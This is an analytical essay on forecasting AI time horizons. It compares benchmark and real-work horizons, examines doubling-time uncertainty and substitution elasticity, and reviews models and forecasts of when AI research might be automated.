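Three days after OpenAI's November report, the writer and investor Ramez Naam used its data to argue that AI performance on real work is far behind performance on benchmarks and falling further behind. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares 80% horizons for the two. The benchmark horizons come from converting models' ECI scores into METR time horizons, and the real-work horizons come from OpenAI's figures and similar ones that Google published for Gemini 4 Argon. Faisal gives the real-work horizons as about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI.

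| Benchmark or forecast | Ratio to OpenAI's internal horizon | Ratio to Google's internal horizon |
|---|---|---|
| ECI converted to METR horizon, same model | 33 | 41 |
| ECI converted to METR horizon, best model on 1 September | 133 | 177 |
| AI 2027 scenario | 111 | 114 |

AI 2027 is a 2025 scenario in which growth is superexponential. The gap between benchmarks and real work depends heavily on which AI model the benchmark estimate describes. Google's internal horizon is nine minutes in both of the first two rows, but the gap is four times larger in the second because the benchmark estimate there is for the best model available from any company. The first row is the fairer test of whether benchmarks overstate what a given model can do at work, and it supports a gap of about five doublings. If the horizons on benchmarks and real work both doubled every 3.6 months, real work would be about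 a year and a half behind.

Naam's second claim, which matters more for the doubling time, is that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than either the METR trend or AI 2027 predicted. According to Faisal, the gap has roughly tripled since June. Some of that increase must come from the forecasts. Tripling is about 1.6 doublings, so even if OpenAI's horizon had not grown at all in those four months, the forecast horizon would have had to double every two and a half months, which is faster than METR's current trend.

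Much of the apparent slowness also comes from the 80% standard. In October, agents succeeded at well under 80% of tasks in both published bands, so a calculation from those bands has to extrapolate to much shorter tasks, and the result depends heavily on how steeply success falls with task length. The next table uses only OpenAI's four percentages. The first two rows use a slope fitted separately to each month (0.69 in March and 0.46 in October), and the last two use the average of those slopes for both months.

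| Method | March | October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon, separate slopes | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% horizon, separate slopes | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |
| 50% horizon, shared slope | 37 minutes | 2 hours 30 minutes | 3.5 months |
| 80% horizon, shared slope | 7 minutes | 28 minutes | 3.5 months |

With separate slopes, the October figure matches Naam's adjusted 16 minutes, and the 80% horizon barely grows. With a shared slope, the 80% horizon doubles as fast as METR's. The same four success rates can therefore support either a gap in growth rates or a constant gap. A shared slope worked better on METR's data, which favours the last two rows, but nobody has published a comparison for OpenAI's tasks. The slope might have flattened if agents improved mainly at long tasks and kept making the same occasional errors on short ones. In that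 case, the second row would matter to a company that wants to leave agents unsupervised.

### Three replies

One of Naam's three objections to the critique is that the ECI may not be the best measure to compare with. Its conversion into hours is rough. Mantell and Stewart give Gemini 4 Argon a score of 166, which is 16 points above GPT-5. If five points correspond to one doubling, Gemini 4 Argon's 80% horizon should be about nine times GPT-5's 25 minutes, or nearly four hours. That is 25 times Google's nine minutes, instead of 41 times. If a doubling takes six points, the gap is about 18-fold. A better measure might halve the gap, but it would be very unlikely to remove it. The objection is stronger against the claim about growth, because an error in the number of points per doubling changes the benchmark's doubling time by the same percentage.

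Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead, in which case data from OpenAI and Google would understate what the best AI can do at work. This might explain part of the larger gaps, but it can't explain the gaps of 33 and 41, which compare each company's models with their own benchmark scores. Anthropic's public models also have no obvious lead, since Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra share the top score on the ECI.

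According to internal Anthropic figures reported by The Rundown AI, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and some of the ratings came from Claude itself. These figures don't settle whether benchmark trends carry over to real work. They measure how work is divided between Claude and people, and can't be converted into a success rate or a time horizon. Naam calls Anthropic irresponsible for withholding the rest of the evidence. METR's staff, who saw the redacted evidence, wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

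The third objection is that some delegated tasks are impossible. A researcher might ask an agent to fix a bug that lies in another team's system, or to find an effect that doesn't exist. METR removes faulty tasks from its collection when it finds them, but nobody screens a researcher's requests. If a share u of tasks is impossible, the success rate can't exceed 1 − u, so when u is 20% or more, no agent has an 80% horizon. Kwa makes the same point about benchmarks in the note for METR. If 2% of a benchmark's tasks were broken, every model would appear to have a 99% horizon of zero.

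Even a smaller share of impossible tasks distorts the 80% horizon. Suppose, as an illustration, that 15% of OpenAI's tasks were impossible in both months. Success on the possible tasks in the two-to-four-hour band would then be 27% in March and 54% in October. Fitting a separate slope for each month, as before, gives 80% horizons of 17 and 34 minutes, which shortens the doubling time from 19 months to about seven. The actual share of impossible tasks is unknown.

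The objection is only partly right, because coping with badly specified requests is part of many jobs. A good researcher notices when a task can't work and proposes another. The natural comparison is with how often OpenAI's own staff would have succeeded at the same tasks in the estimated time, but no one has measured that. Skilled people failed in about half of their attempts at METR's longer tasks, so an 80% success rate may be more than most people would achieve.

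### How much a few months can show

Four months is too short to measure a difference in doubling times unless the difference is extreme. Suppose again that the checkable horizon doubles every 3.6 months and the messy one every 7.2. From June to October, the first would grow 2.2-fold and the second 1.5-fold, so the gap would widen by a factor of about 1.5. Kwa puts the usual error in a METR horizon at a factor of about two in each direction. Measuring the change in the gap takes four such horizons, two at each date. If their errors were independent, the change would be uncertain by a factor of about four in each direction, and the gap would take 14 months to widen that much. Some errors affect every model alike and cancel out, which would shorten the time needed, but probably not to four months. OpenAI's internal horizons also have an error that METR's don't, because the tasks change from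 month to month.

Naam's internal horizons are below 30 minutes, where Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty hardly rises with task length, while the benchmark horizons are well above that. If research tasks behave like METR's, a given gain in ability should have lengthened the internal horizon unusually fast, so slow growth there would be stronger evidence of a rate gap than equally slow growth at several hours. But the internal 80% horizon may be extrapolated from results on longer tasks, in which case it is weak evidence of how agents actually do on 15-minute ones.

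There is therefore good evidence that models perform worse on real work than on benchmarks. OpenAI found that its own models do worse on the tasks its employees assign than on METR's original tasks, and no plausible correction removes a gap of 20-fold or more at 80% success. The evidence that models also improve more slowly on real work is much weaker. There is good reason to expect slower improvement, because developers can train on checkable tasks much more easily, but the only published before-and-after figures from real research work fit a constant gap at least as well as a widening one.

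OpenAI could find out more without waiting another year by giving October's agents a random sample of the tasks that researchers delegated in March, with the files restored as they were. With the same tasks on both dates, any rise in success would come from the agents. People who didn't know which agent had done the work could judge the results, including those that the classifier had marked as uncertain. If March's agents also attempted tasks from October, the comparison would show whether researchers had delegated harder or easier work as their agents improved.

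## Forecasting when different tasks double at different speeds

If AI improves more slowly on messy work than on checkable work, one exponential isn't enough for a forecast. The forecaster has to project each task family separately and then combine the projections. The same projections can show AI speeding up or slowing down, depending on the method used to combine them.

### How far behind a task family is

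If a task family's horizon is now h and doubles every T months, it reaches H after T · log₂(H/h) months. Another family with the same doubling time but a horizon k times shorter trails it by a constant T · log₂ k months, as computer use trails software. A fiftyfold gap means a lag of about 23 months when the doubling time is four months, and 9.4 years when it is 20 months, as it is for driving. A thousandfold gap is about ten doublings, which take a little over three years at the faster rate and nearly 17 years at the slower.

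When the doubling times differ, the lag also depends on the milestone. If the fast family has horizon h and doubling time T_f, and the slow one has a horizon k times shorter and doubling time T_s, then

lag = T_s · log₂ k + (T_s − T_f) · log₂(H/h).

Suppose the fast family has a 16-hour horizon that doubles every four months, and the slow family has a horizon 50 times shorter that doubles every eight months. The slow family reaches a horizon of one work week (40 hours) about four years after the fast one, and a horizon of one work year (2,000 hours) about six years after it.

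In July 2025, METR suggested that within five years AI might reach horizons of days to weeks even on tasks where it could then replace people for only seconds to minutes. The horizon for computer use was about two minutes in March 2025, so it needs 10.2 doublings to reach 40 hours, or one work week. To reach that by mid-2030, the horizon has to double at least every six months or so. The rough estimates of its doubling time from OSWorld 2.0 range from 4.7 months to about nine, which would put the one-week horizon between early 2029 and late 2032.

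### Errors in the doubling time

An error in the estimate of today's horizon shifts every forecast date by the same amount, but an error in the doubling time shifts distant dates more, because it changes the wait for each milestone by the same percentage.

ErnestScribbler tested a systematic error of a factor of 2.3, which equals 1.2 doublings. A 10% error in the doubling time has a larger effect than that once more than 12 doublings remain. The doubling time is often uncertain by more than 10%. For example, the confidence interval for METR's January estimate of 131 days extends to 161 days. If the true figure is 161 days, the error in the doubling time outweighs the systematic error in the level after about five doublings.

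The choice of period matters even more. METR's series has a doubling time of 196 days since 2019 but 89 days since 2024. Forecasts based on these two rates differ by a factor of about five after one year and about 100 after three years.

### An average that speeds up and a job that slows down

A hypothetical service engineer writes control software, does paperwork and drives to customers. AI's horizon doubles every four months in programming, every six months in paperwork and every twelve months in driving. Programming starts with the shortest horizon and driving with the longest. The table shows the horizons in hours.

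| Year | Programming | Paperwork | Driving | Average | Shortest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 4 | 1.75 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 4.7 | 2 |
| 2 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 3 | 128 | 64 | 32 | 75 | 32 |
| 4 | 1,024 | 256 | 64 | 448 | 64 |
| 5 | 8,192 | 1,024 | 128 | 3,115 | 128 |

The average grows 2.7-fold in the first year and sevenfold in the fifth, although none of the three families has sped up. If family i grows at the proportional rate gᵢ and makes up a share wᵢ of the total, the average grows at the rate g = Σ wᵢgᵢ. Families that grow faster than g gain share, and the others lose it. Differentiating gives

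dg/dt = Σ wᵢ(gᵢ − g)².

The right side can't be negative, and it is zero only if all the families grow equally fast. The growth rate of an average of exponentials with different rates therefore keeps rising until the fastest makes up almost the whole total. In Todd's figures, growth in the combined revenue of AI companies sped up in the same way.

An index that averages the logarithms of the horizons doesn't have this problem. In the example, it rises by two doublings every year. The ECI is closer to this kind of index, so when its growth speeds up, a mixture of steady rates is a less likely explanation.

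The last column matters for automating the whole job, because the engineer's work isn't finished until every part is. The shortest horizon grows eightfold a year while programming is the weakest part, then twofold a year once driving is. Extending the trend from the first two years would give a forecast of 8,192 hours in year five, but the actual figure is 128. The average passes 128 hours after about three years and four months, but the shortest horizon doesn't reach it until year five.

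Even the shortest horizon overstates how well AI can do work that combines all three kinds of task. In year two, AI has a 50% chance of completing a 16-hour task of each kind, so if the failures are independent, it has only a one-in-eight chance of completing all three.

METR similarly concludes that the date of automation for AI research and the wider economy will probably depend on progress in the last skills to be automated. Its comparison included little evidence about such skills because computer use was the only area with short time horizons, so METR couldn't tell whether weak areas generally catch up or stagnate.

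### How easily one task can replace another

Most jobs fall between these extremes. If driving is the bottleneck, the company may be able to diagnose more faults remotely and send the engineer out less often. Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If one input becomes 1% more expensive relative to another, a buyer who wants the same result at the lowest cost will use about σ% less of the first relative to the second. σ is very high for two brands of petrol and zero for left and right shoes, because extra left shoes can't make up for missing right ones.

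A standard formula covers the whole range. For three equally important parts in amounts x₁, x₂ and x₃, output is

R = [(x₁^ρ + x₂^ρ + x₃^ρ)/3]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

With unlimited substitution, ρ is 1 and R is the ordinary average. As σ approaches zero, R approaches the smallest of the three amounts. The next table applies the formula to the engineer's job, using the horizons as rough stand-ins for how much of each part AI can do.

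| σ | Output in year 5 | Doubling time at the start | Doubling time in year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 3,115 | 9.3 months | 4.2 months |
| 1 | 1,024 | 6 months | 6 months |
| 0.61 | 454 | 4.8 months | 9.2 months |
| 0 | 128 | 4 months | 12 months |

Total growth eventually approaches the pace of the fastest part if σ is above 1, and the pace of the slowest if σ is below 1. Even a forecaster who knows all three doubling times exactly can't tell whether total growth will speed up or slow down without knowing which side of 1 σ is on.

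### A model of AI research

In October 2026, Tadepalli applied this formula to AI research to find out whether progress could keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips and researchers. AI and people can both do some research tasks, but only people can do the others. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work AI does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power.

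Tadepalli sets σ at 0.61, with a range from 0 to 0.83. The central value comes from GATE, Epoch AI's economic model of automation, because nobody has estimated σ for AI research. It determines how much the remaining human tasks hold research back. If AI can do a share α of the tasks, then even unlimited AI labour can raise research output to at most

(1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

times what the human staff would produce alone.

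| Share of tasks AI can do | σ = 0 | σ = 0.61 | σ = 0.83 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 6 times | 59 times |
| 90% | 10 times | about 370 times | about 760,000 times |

Tadepalli uses the time horizon to estimate how fast α rises, assuming that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and no longer ones. Tadepalli also assumes that, above four hours, the share of research hours spent on tasks longer than t falls as t^(−1.31). In that range, each doubling of the horizon automates 1 − 2^(−1.31), or about 60%, of the work that only people could do before.

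The exponent comes from METR's tasks with measured human times, only 15 of which take more than four hours. When Tadepalli starts the fit at one hour instead, the exponent is 0.52, and each doubling automates only 30% of the remaining work.

For progress to keep accelerating without more chips or staff, two ratios must both be above 1. Tadepalli calls them the efficiency returns and the capability returns. With growth rates per year, they are

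efficiency returns = 0.92 / 0.86 ≈ 1.07,

capability returns = (1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) / (0.39 × 0.86) ≈ 3.5.

Here 0.92 is the growth rate of efficiency, and 0.86 is the growth rate of research staff. The time horizon's growth rate is 1.93, which corresponds to METR's 131-day doubling time, and 0.46 is the share of that growth due to algorithms. Finally, 0.39 is 1 − σ.

Efficiency and capability both need to improve. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks ever faster, but the tasks people still have to do limit the pace of research. Economists call this the Baumol effect. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks, so the supply of AI labour doesn't grow.

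Tadepalli drew 200,000 sets of inputs from their ranges. The efficiency returns were above 1 for 56% of the sets and the capability returns for 85%, but both were above 1 for only 49%. Tadepalli warns that the data are too weak to treat 49% as the probability of a self-sustaining acceleration. The finding that efficiency is the likely bottleneck is more robust, since the efficiency returns were the lower of the two in 80% of the sets.

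In this model, knowing the time horizon's doubling time exactly would remove almost none of the uncertainty about whether progress keeps accelerating. Knowing σ would remove about 2%, and knowing the growth rate of efficiency would remove 45%. σ matters little because, with the other inputs at their central values, the capability returns would be about 1.35 even if σ were zero, which is still well above 1. Efficiency growth matters more because estimates of it range from 0.09 to 1.17 a year.

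This result depends on assuming the same horizon for all research tasks, although models are weaker at those that need judgement. If choosing what to study has a slower-growing horizon, the share of work left to people will eventually shrink at that slower pace. With the other inputs unchanged, the capability returns fall below 1 if the slower horizon takes more than about 15 months to double, but nobody has measured its doubling time.

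The model also omits compute for experiments, which makes sustained acceleration look easier. But two other simplifications could make acceleration look harder than it is. In the model, AI never automates all research, and AI that chooses research directions better than any person counts only as a gain in efficiency.

### Cotra's forecast for 2026

In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast on the blog Planned Obsolescence was a 24-hour horizon by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. Counting from the release of Claude Opus 4.5, which then held the record, the median implies a doubling time of 5.7 months, and the 20th and 80th percentiles imply 8.1 and 4.3 months respectively. Cotra went slightly above the long-run trend in case the faster recent pace was real.

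Two weeks later, METR published its revised doubling times. From the same starting point, the 131-day doubling time gives a time horizon of about 40 hours at the end of 2026, and the 89-day doubling time gives about 110 hours.

Cotra didn't take METR's February estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 literally, but found the results behind it hard to dismiss. Of the 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. With ten months left, Cotra no longer thought it plausible that AI would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks at the end of the year. Cotra's new guess, also on Planned Obsolescence, was over 100 hours.

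Nearly all of this revision came from the doubling rate. Going from 24 hours to 100 takes about two doublings, and METR's new tasks raised Opus 4.5's time horizon by only about a seventh of a doubling.

The second forecast may have been too high. In November, Faisal reported that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. That is close to the 80th percentile of Cotra's first forecast and well short of 100 hours. The comparison is rough because METR had changed its tasks again by then.

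Other forecasters also revised their views early in 2026. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one forecaster moved their median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because of METR's new data. That milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes a similar surprise, but only about software tasks that are easy and cheap to check.

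Cotra's forecasts for 2025 had overestimated progress on almost every benchmark, with FrontierMath the main exception, so there was no reason from that record to expect the 2026 forecast to be too low. Anyone who corrected for the earlier bias would have predicted less than 24 hours for 2026.

Cotra did not change the January forecast for AI research as a whole, which was a 10% chance that AI would fully or almost fully automate it by the end of the year. The test was whether the leading company could dismiss all its technical staff and have its progress slow by less than 25%. Some other forecasters thought 10% was too high, but after Opus 4.6 it seemed about right to Cotra again. A much longer software horizon was not enough, because research also needs judgement and creativity, and AI still seemed worse than people at both.

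Dividing the work could partly avoid this bottleneck. If AI systems could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some could act as managers and split a large project into pieces for the others. But Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because splitting a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months. The project would then depend on whether AI could do a two-month planning task, even if it could do every piece.
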